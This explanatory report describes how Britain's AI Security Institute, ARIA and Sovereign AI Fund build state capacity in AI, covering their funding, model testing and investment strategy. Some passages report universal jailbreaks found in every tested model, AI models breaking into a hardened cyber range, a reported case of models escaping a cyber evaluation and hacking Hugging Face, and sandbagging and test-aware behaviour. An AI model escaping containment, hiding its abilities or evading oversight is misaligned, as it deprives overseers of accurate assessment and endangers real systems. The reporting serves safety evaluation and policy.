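# The UK Sovereign AI Fund, the AI Security Institute and ARIA: how the British state builds its own capacity in AI

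## What state capacity in AI means and how Britain came to have three AI bodies

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do. In artificial intelligence (AI), it includes examining an advanced model without relying on the company that built it, paying for research that private investors avoid, and owning a share of the industry the country depends on. Britain has a public body for each of these tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that will probably fail but could change a field if it works, and AI is one of its many subjects. The Sovereign AI Fund invests in young British AI companies. "Sovereign AI" means a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on, and people disagree about how much of it Britain needs.

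### State capacity in political science and economics

In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, which is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, which is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Much later work builds on this distinction. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but could not assess every household's income. A modern democratic government can tax wages before workers receive them but must bargain with parliaments, courts and voters over what it does.

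Mann traced infrastructural power to practical techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and measures, and fast transport, none of which belonged to the state alone. AI is a technique of this sort. Private companies build the strongest models, so a government that wants to understand them starts out knowing less than the companies do.

*The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), by the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, treats state capacity as an investment. In their model, fiscal capacity limits the tax rate that the state can collect, and legal capacity limits how well it can protect property and enforce contracts. A government can spend money now to raise either limit later, but it does not know whether it or a rival will then be in office. It therefore invests more if it expects to stay in power, or if the future revenue will go to something that every group wants,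 such as defence in a war. The two capacities also reinforce each other. Better contract enforcement makes the economy larger, which increases tax revenue, and the prospect of more revenue makes a better tax system worth building.

Britain's AI bodies fit this picture in one respect, because each government paid for something its successors would control. Boris Johnson's government legislated for ARIA, Rishi Sunak's set up AISI, Keir Starmer's launched the fund, and Andy Burnham, Prime Minister in late 2026, has inherited all three.

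A government that can collect taxes and run courts may still be unable to examine a language model, so this section divides state capacity in AI into money, staff, knowledge, legal powers and organisation. The amount of money matters, and so does how far ahead a body can count on it. Staff are hard to hire because AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. Knowledge is what officials understand about the technology beyond what its makers publish. Legal powers determine whether the state can require a company to hand over a model or can only ask. Organisation covers who makes decisions, how quickly, and how much freedom ministers give them. A government can be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2026, but its founders gave it no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

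### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes with almost every major release, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for ways around the safeguards. They report what they find while the developer can still make changes. If the developer gives the testers access without a legal duty to do so, this is called voluntary access.

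An equity investment is money given to a company in exchange for a share of its ownership. Suppose a fund puts £2 million into a company that its owners value at £8 million. The company is now worth £10 million and the fund owns a fifth of it. If a buyer later pays £100 million for the company, the fund receives £20 million, provided no new investors have reduced its share. If the company fails, the fund usually loses its whole investment. A grant brings no such return, and a lender gets back only the loan plus interest.

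A GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, for one hour. A job that uses 100 GPUs for ten hours takes 1,000 GPU-hours. Public bodies can give out GPU-hours much as they give out money. In Britain they do so through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded group of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

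### ARIA and the Act of 2022

ARIA is the oldest of the three bodies, and ministers did not design it for AI. The explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, 2022) trace the idea to the Queen's Speech of December 2019, in which the government promised long-term funding for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" ideas. The March 2020 Budget committed £800 million. The model was the American Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, the defence research agency whose ARPANET formed the basis for the internet.

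Ministers said the problem was how the state approves spending. The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) explained that large government projects generally need a clear budget, fixed objectives and a forecast of their economic effects well in advance. Nobody can honestly supply these for research whose results are unknown. Ministers placed ARIA outside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, because UKRI's governance arrangements did not permit the methods they wanted to try. They also promised that ARIA would choose its own subjects. The statement mentioned AI in passing, as an example of a technology with many uses.

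The Act received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, and section 3, which deals with research that carries a high risk of failure, took effect on 25 January 2023. ARIA's staff have since moved the agency towards AI. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can show new AI hardware, and 12 projects on AI systems that plan and run scientific experiments.

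### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

AISI, which now tests AI models, began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the taskforce on 24 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are trained on huge amounts of data and can be put to many uses. The government's reasons, set out in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, were largely economic. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities so that public services could benefit from the technology, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying systems for those services. Safety was part of the plan, mainly as a way to win the trust of the public and business.

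Two months later safety research had become the priority. On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth, an investor who had co-written a yearly report on AI progress since 2018, as the taskforce's chair (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The taskforce's first task was research ahead of a global AI safety summit that Britain was to host that autumn. AI companies had already promised it early or priority access to their models.

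By the autumn ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute opened on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's task as making sure that developers were not "marking their own homework".

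The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, set out the argument in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret national security knowledge that only governments have. Officials added that they could not write good policy for a technology they did not understand. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Officials said it was not a regulator and would not decide whether a company could release a model.

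Only part of the taskforce moved into the institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that two of the taskforce's jobs would stay in DSIT as policy work: finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The second had been central to the April announcement, but it had no separate body until the Sovereign AI Unit appeared in 2025.

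Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He wanted the name to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, which ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, since bias had been among the 2023 evaluation priorities. Hogarth, still the chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start.

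### The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Sovereign AI Fund

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which led to the fund, came out in January 2025, a month before the renaming. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA and had advised ministers on the taskforce in 2023, wrote it. Its 50 recommendations fall into three groups: the foundations of AI, such as computing power, data and skills; the use of AI across the economy and public services; and home-grown AI companies. The government agreed with all 50, though with some only in part, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing. One recommendation was to expand the AIRR to at least 20 times its capacity by 2030.

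Clifford argued in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that Britain had "to lead in both building and using AI", because using other countries' AI would not be enough. It needed serious companies at several levels of the industry, from computing to finished products. In a one-year update in January 2026, the UK government (2026) counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. The government scored itself, and an action can count as met when ministers have set something up, before anyone can tell whether it works.

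Official accounts differ on when the Sovereign AI Unit began. The early 2025 press release on AISI's new name attributes the government's agreement with the AI company Anthropic to "the UK's new Sovereign AI unit", but DSIT (2026) dated the unit to November 2025 in its annual report. Most likely, a small team existed from early 2025 and became a formal unit, with up to £500 million, later that year. In its first year, the unit gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and put £8 million into OpenBind, which produces data for finding new drugs. It also expanded a fellowship scheme that ARIA ran with a venture capital firm.

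Liz Kendall, by then Technology Secretary, launched the unit as an investment fund on 16 April 2026. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", to gain more control over the technology and a larger share of the benefits. She also complained that too many government departments pass decisions between them and that the people deciding may lack the right experience. The fund would therefore have an investment committee free from political interference and would move as fast as a private venture fund.

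Johnson's ministers had made much the same complaint in 2021. They cited the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, as a lesson for ARIA. Sunak's ministers later used it as the model for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, now sits on ARIA's board. Each time, ministers concluded that a small expert team working partly outside normal procedure would do better than an ordinary department.

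### The three bodies in December 2026

ARIA and AISI receive a small share of public research spending. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years from April 2026, with about 2% going to ARIA and about 0.4% to AISI. ARIA's budget nearly doubles over the period, while AISI's stays flat, at a level meant to maintain its current operations. The government then promised AISI another £120 million ahead of the Budget of 28 October 2026, equal to half its four-year allocation, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

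In July 2026, the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Science and support for growing firms went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention ARIA or the fund. ARIA fits most naturally in DBIST, but the fund could fit in either department.

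Supporters of the three bodies have different ideas of what a government should do about AI: test it, own part of it, or fund the research that private investors neglect. Some critics want the state to do less of all this, and others want far more.

| Body | What it produces | Legal form | Budget | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests of advanced models, research on their risks | Directorate of a government department | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Cabinet Office |
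| Sovereign AI Fund | Equity investments, computing time and other help for British AI companies | Unit set up inside a government department, with its own investment committee | Up to £500 million in total | DSIT until July 2026; not named in the fact sheet on the break-up |
| ARIA | Funding for high-risk research in many fields, including AI | Public body with its own Act of Parliament | £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30 | DSIT until July 2026; probably DBIST since |

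## The AI Security Institute and the case for a state that tests AI itself

A government that cannot examine an AI model has to rely on its developer's account of what the model can do, and the developer has a product to sell and competitors to beat. Even an honest company can miss a danger, because few of its staff have worked on biological weapons or defended a country's networks. Officials also cannot tell from a company's safety report which tests the company left out.

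The AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give ministers another source of information about AI risks. According to its official page, its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, said in remarks carried by Computer Weekly that its job is to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said that the speed of the technology compared with governments "keeps me up at night". If a state waits for an alarming model to appear before it hires people to test one, it will be too late.

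The argument was tested in practice in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, AISI was the only body outside the United States given access to the model to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. Without AISI, British ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's account and whatever the American government chose to share.

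A public tester can also test rival companies' models on the same tasks, which a developer has less reason to do. Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that AISI should test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He added that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

A government could buy some of this knowledge instead. Private security firms already test models for developers, and METR, an American non-profit, publishes its own measurements, using a method that AISI has adopted. But outside testers usually lack the state's secret knowledge, and a department that buys an evaluation still needs someone who can judge its quality. The state therefore has a reason to have its own expert testers, but not to do all the testing itself. AISI relies on outside firms to help build some of its tests.

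The AI Security Institute's leaders say they designed it "like a startup in the government". It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit there and work more closely with its American counterpart. Later that year, the two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute describes its technical work as following what developers are building, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and finding ways to reduce those risks.

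### How an evaluation works

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers six areas: cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work alone on long tasks, loss of human control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. Staff begin an evaluation with a harm and break it into steps they can test. To copy itself across the internet, for example, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find computing power, install itself there and keep its access. The institute has tasks for each of these steps.

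Some tasks are questions that software can mark. Others require a long piece of work, such as a laboratory plan, or put the model in a simulated environment where it has to act. The rest involve people. Specialists try to break a model's safeguards, and "uplift" studies compare volunteers who attempt a task with an AI model to volunteers who have only the internet. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

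AISI then needs access to the model. Developers provide this voluntarily, usually over the internet, sometimes before release and sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public version will have. AISI often cannot retrain the model, although a determined attacker with a copy could. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already received recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

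A language model on its own only produces text. Testers therefore place it in a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, read the results and try again. They also set a budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Both choices affect the score. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary one needed. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers used a weak scaffold or too small a budget.

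Testers must also keep the model contained. According to eWeek, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had escaped from a cyber evaluation, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AISI normally repeats each task ten times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. If it succeeds in three attempts out of ten, its score on that task is 0.3. The overall score is the average across all the tasks, and the margin of uncertainty comes from the standard error:

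SE = s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. With 70 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.05, so a gap of five percentage points between two models could easily be chance. Adding tasks would reduce that uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

A model's test score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38%, while the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. Uplift studies address the main concern more directly by measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. In one study, non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology laboratory plan had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who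 used only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about one in three of the AI group had.

AISI then tells the developer what it found. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, Narayan said the aim is to find vulnerabilities with developers and fix them before many people use the system. AISI publishes its findings last, and leaves many unpublished. Until the end of 2025 it had mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This secrecy is hard to avoid when testing concerns weapons, but it means outsiders have to trust AISI, much as AISI would have to trust the companies if it did no testing of its own.

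### Inspect, research and grants

AISI has made much of its testing software public. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free software library for evaluating language models. Inspect handles the parts that most evaluations have in common: the instructions to the model, the tools it may use, conversations over several turns, and marking, which a second model can do. In a progress report the following month, AISI said that companies, universities, governments and civil society all had a part in AI safety, and that open-source software could help them coordinate. It released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, in November 2024, and there is now a version of Inspect for cyber tests. A university that uses Inspect can run a published test in the same way as AISI and see whether it gets the same result.

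The institute also funds outside research. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, which focuses more on the institutions and infrastructure where AI is used than on the models themselves. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025. It has also offered bounties for new evaluations and better scaffolds.

The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with about £15 million, is larger. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and gives some researchers computing time as well. Its backers include ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The scheme takes AISI beyond evaluations, which can show that a model's safeguards fail, and into funding research on how to build better ones.

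AISI also studies how people can oversee AI systems and whether this will become harder as the systems improve.

### Zero Energy, a test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zorz reported that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence body, helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with many of the protections a careful company would use.

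AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range built without one. This made success more informative, because a model that got in had found a weakness the designers did not know about. It would also have made failure harder to interpret, because nobody could be sure that a way in existed.

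AISI gave three OpenAI models the same goal, administrative control of the research section, and no further help.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Press coverage highlighted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and does not show how quickly a human attacker would have got in.

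A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times out of twelve about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so this result does not prove that the model always succeeds. But luck cannot explain the result, and the larger uncertainty is how closely one network resembles others.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

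Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The network had automatic protections but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start from outside and attacks that start from a foothold.

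Other conditions made the test harder, or at least held the models back. The models had no internet access or human guidance, and AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget would have improved the results. The simulated network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but it fits the danger to a particular company less well, because a security team might have caught the models.

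OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", the highest level for cyber ability in its safety framework, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, if a network without defenders counts as hardened.

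Irregular, a private tester, reached a more cautious view of the older model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy could not measure this skill because nobody was watching the network. The two evaluations used different targets, so their results need not conflict. Together they suggest that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at getting into a network but little better at staying unnoticed there.

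AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. The public learned of AISI's findings about two weeks after the launch.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

A year before Zero Energy, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the public its first broad view of the institute's results, drawn from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI combined the results and left out the models' names to show the direction of progress rather than rank companies.

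The AI Security Institute's best-known finding was that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone doubled about every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI measured length by the time a human expert would need, and estimated the length of task each model could finish half the time. It presented eight months as an upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that the best models completed rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

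AISI found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it tested, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks took far more work than others. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months apart from the first. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI concluded that protection depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its safeguards.

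The report's findings on society were less alarming than many people had expected. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of those who used chatbots, or about 13% of eligible voters, had looked up election topics with one in the week before the 2024 general election. Randomised trials found that chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved political knowledge by almost the same amount. In other experiments, larger models were better at changing people's minds, and techniques that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A separate survey of 2,028 people found that a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year.

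The cyber findings went out of date quickly. In December 2025 AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, and in one of its ranges they seldom got past the first of nine markers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a whole range called The Last Ones, and by November both Astra models had solved Zero Energy. AISI said in 2026 that the doubling time was "every few months" and getting shorter. A yearly report is too slow for a field like this, and the evaluations of single models that AISI now publishes are more useful to anyone who has to act on the findings.

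### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. This is useful to researchers, and to firms that want to keep their data private. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once people have copies. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, have been the strongest at cyber tasks throughout AISI's testing. This gives defenders time to prepare before open models catch up.

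*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was AISI's first measurement of this delay. Staff tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert. The models also attempted The Last Ones, a longer exercise with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

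| Open-weight model | On the 70 short tasks | On The Last Ones | Cost of a full run on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

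AISI's headline figure is that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The upper end holds only for GLM-5.2. On the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it fell short of a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the best of its time. AISI gave the range results less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It did little to get the best out of the open models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are. Both open models cost less to run than their closed equivalents. A full run of either Opus model cost about $85.

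CAISI, the American government's testing body, reached a similar figure by assessing GLM-5.2's overall abilities, not only its cyber abilities. It judged them to be close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model of similar cyber ability between about March and June 2027. AISI warned against such projections, because its July results did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In August there was a sign that they might come close. Z.ai announced that the successor to its GLM-5.2 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That delay would give companies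 and hospitals little time to prepare their defences.

### What a test can and cannot show

A model's success in a test is stronger evidence than its failure. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, it showed that it could do so under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. An evaluation can therefore show a government that a model is dangerous, but any finding that it is not dangerous is provisional. This is one reason why AISI, after its first year, described its tests as an empirical basis for governments to decide whether, when and how to intervene, and not as "government safety certificates".

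Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that did so could behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. For the Trends Report, AISI staff used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging. They found no case of a model reasoning openly about holding back, though in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search was limited because it relied mostly on what the models wrote down. When staff instructed models to underperform, some did so convincingly, and detection became less accurate on harder tasks. A high score is hard to fake, so this problem does little to weaken a result like Zero Energy. It matters far more for reassuring results, and most of all for tests of how a model chooses to behave.

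A former insider quoted in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* says that AISI's early access to models cannot reveal every risk, because some appear only when companies and government agencies use a system.

The speaker now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI safety. AISI has also begun to study AI systems in use. When a popular AI companion service went down in June 2025, AISI researchers watched an online forum for its users and counted more than 30 times the usual number of posts in an hour. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, which no test of the model before release would have revealed.

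## The Sovereign AI Fund and the case for public stakes in AI companies

Ministers learn from testing what an AI model can do, but testing doesn't make Britain a place where companies build AI. The Sovereign AI Fund is meant to do that by buying shares in British AI companies and giving them help that a private investor cannot.

The case for the fund begins with who owns British technology. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and SoftBank of Japan bought Arm, a Cambridge chip designer, in 2016. Both still do much of their work in Britain, but most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. The fund's strategy, Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), counts both companies as successes but says British firms have "too often" had to raise capital abroad. A company that can raise £50 million only in California will have Californian shareholders, and may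 soon move its head office there too. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in November 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), that Britain has some of the world's best scientific ideas but too much of the resulting industry and wealth ends up elsewhere.

The shortage of capital is narrower than this suggests. By the fund's figures, venture investment in British AI doubled in a year to $7.9 billion, or nearly £6 billion. The fund's original £500 million, spread over several years, is less than a tenth of that. If British companies lack money, it is mainly in later rounds, when they need hundreds of millions at once, and the fund is too small to fill that gap. On that gap, James Wise, the fund's chair and a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton, said at the launch in April 2026 that an early investment could change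 a company's course, as Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* reported. When founders later needed more money, he said, the fund would introduce them to the best investors in the world and to the British Business Bank, the state's development bank.

Wise described the fund's staff as venture investors who back companies they consider national priorities "on commercial terms". A company must therefore both matter to the country and have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". These requirements exclude some firms that Britain might want but that would never make money, and they give the fund a reason to turn down a company that a minister favours.

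The other half of the case is that a government can offer more than money. According to the fund's website, *Backing British AI Startups* (Sovereign AI), "any serious VC can write a cheque", but only the state can open its supercomputers, speed up a visa or become a company's first large customer. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary who launched the fund, credited it to a government that "believes in an active state". The government kept that view after the Prime Minister changed in 2026. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, described AI as the clearest case of a field that needs the state when he presented the October Budget.

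### A "sovereign edge" instead of self-sufficiency

The Sovereign AI Fund proposes to seek a "sovereign edge" by investing in the few fields where Britain is already strong and public backing could decide whether a company becomes a world leader. It does not aim for self-sufficiency, which would require Britain to have its own chips, data centres, models and applications. Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, and its companies spend far less on models than the American leaders do. The fund argues that building a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry could cut Britain off from the best foreign technology.

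The argument for this is that it gives Britain bargaining power. Britain will depend on foreign AI whatever it does, and a foreign supplier or its government could raise the price or cut off access. That is less likely if the supplier's country also needs something from Britain. A few British companies that others cannot easily replace might therefore protect the country better than a second-rate version of the whole AI industry. When the fund invested in a chip company that summer, Narayan said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage" (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). American officials have noticed how modest this aim is. *Market Intelligence*, a US government page for exporters, quotes the British view that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control" and adds that Britain acknowledges it has no technology industry without American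 companies.

The argument depends on at least one of the companies becoming hard to replace and on the government being able to use that position, neither of which has happened yet. A small shareholding would not let the government do so, because a minority investor cannot order a company to stop supplying a customer. Governments get that power from laws such as export controls, which apply to a company in Britain whoever owns it. Public shares add to Britain's leverage mainly if they help a company grow large in Britain when it would otherwise have stayed small or left.

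### The entrepreneurial state

The fund's reasoning owes much to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, although neither its strategy nor Kendall's launch speech mentions her. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argued that governments should take risks as well as repair markets. American public agencies paid for much of the early, uncertain work behind the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens. Private companies later built profitable products on that work, but the public received little of the reward beyond ordinary tax revenue. Mazzucato proposed that the state should sometimes keep a share of the gains, for example by holding equity.

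Several of the fund's ideas closely match Mazzucato's argument. The fund describes its investments as "crowding in" private capital, meaning that public money attracts private money instead of replacing it. Sovereign AI's *Building Britain's AI Future* says the fund looks for fields where "Britain can share in your success". The match is weaker on timing. In Mazzucato's examples, the state invested first, when no private investor would. The fund invests alongside private investors, at the same price, and some of its companies had plenty of willing backers. ARIA's research funding is closer to the risk-taking Mazzucato had in mind. The fund comes closest when it lends young companies time on public supercomputers and asks for a chance to invest later.

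### What a company receives

Start-ups raise money in rounds, starting with a small "seed" round, followed by larger ones called Series A, B and C. The fund buys shares in a round alongside private investors and on market terms, so it neither gets a discount nor subsidises the company. This gives taxpayers some protection, because investors risking their own money have good reason to refuse an inflated price. It also means the fund should do well only if the private investors do.

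The strategy promises "delegated authority to match the speed of the market". In government, delegated authority is permission to spend up to a set limit without seeking higher approval each time. As an example of the result, Wise said the team met a company's founders on a Monday, examined the business on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday. This was a good answer to some private investors who had predicted that the fund would be slow, but one day is a short time to examine a company that wants public money.

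The people making these decisions mostly come from venture capital. Sovereign AI's *The Investment Team* lists Suzanne Ashman as managing partner, Joséphine Kant as investment partner and Will Bushby as an investor, with Wise as chair. Kant previously worked at Y Combinator, the American firm that funds and trains start-ups. Ministers have promised to stay out of the choice of companies, but they still influence the choice of fields, and the Chancellor announced the fund's newest field.

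Computing time is the most unusual part of the offer. A company can receive up to one million free GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year, or about 1,370 for a month. If renting a similar GPU cost £2 an hour, the full award would be worth £2 million, more than the smallest of the fund's investments. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, applicants must do substantial AI research and development in Britain, and assessors look at how relevant the work is to British capability. The first round of applications has closed.

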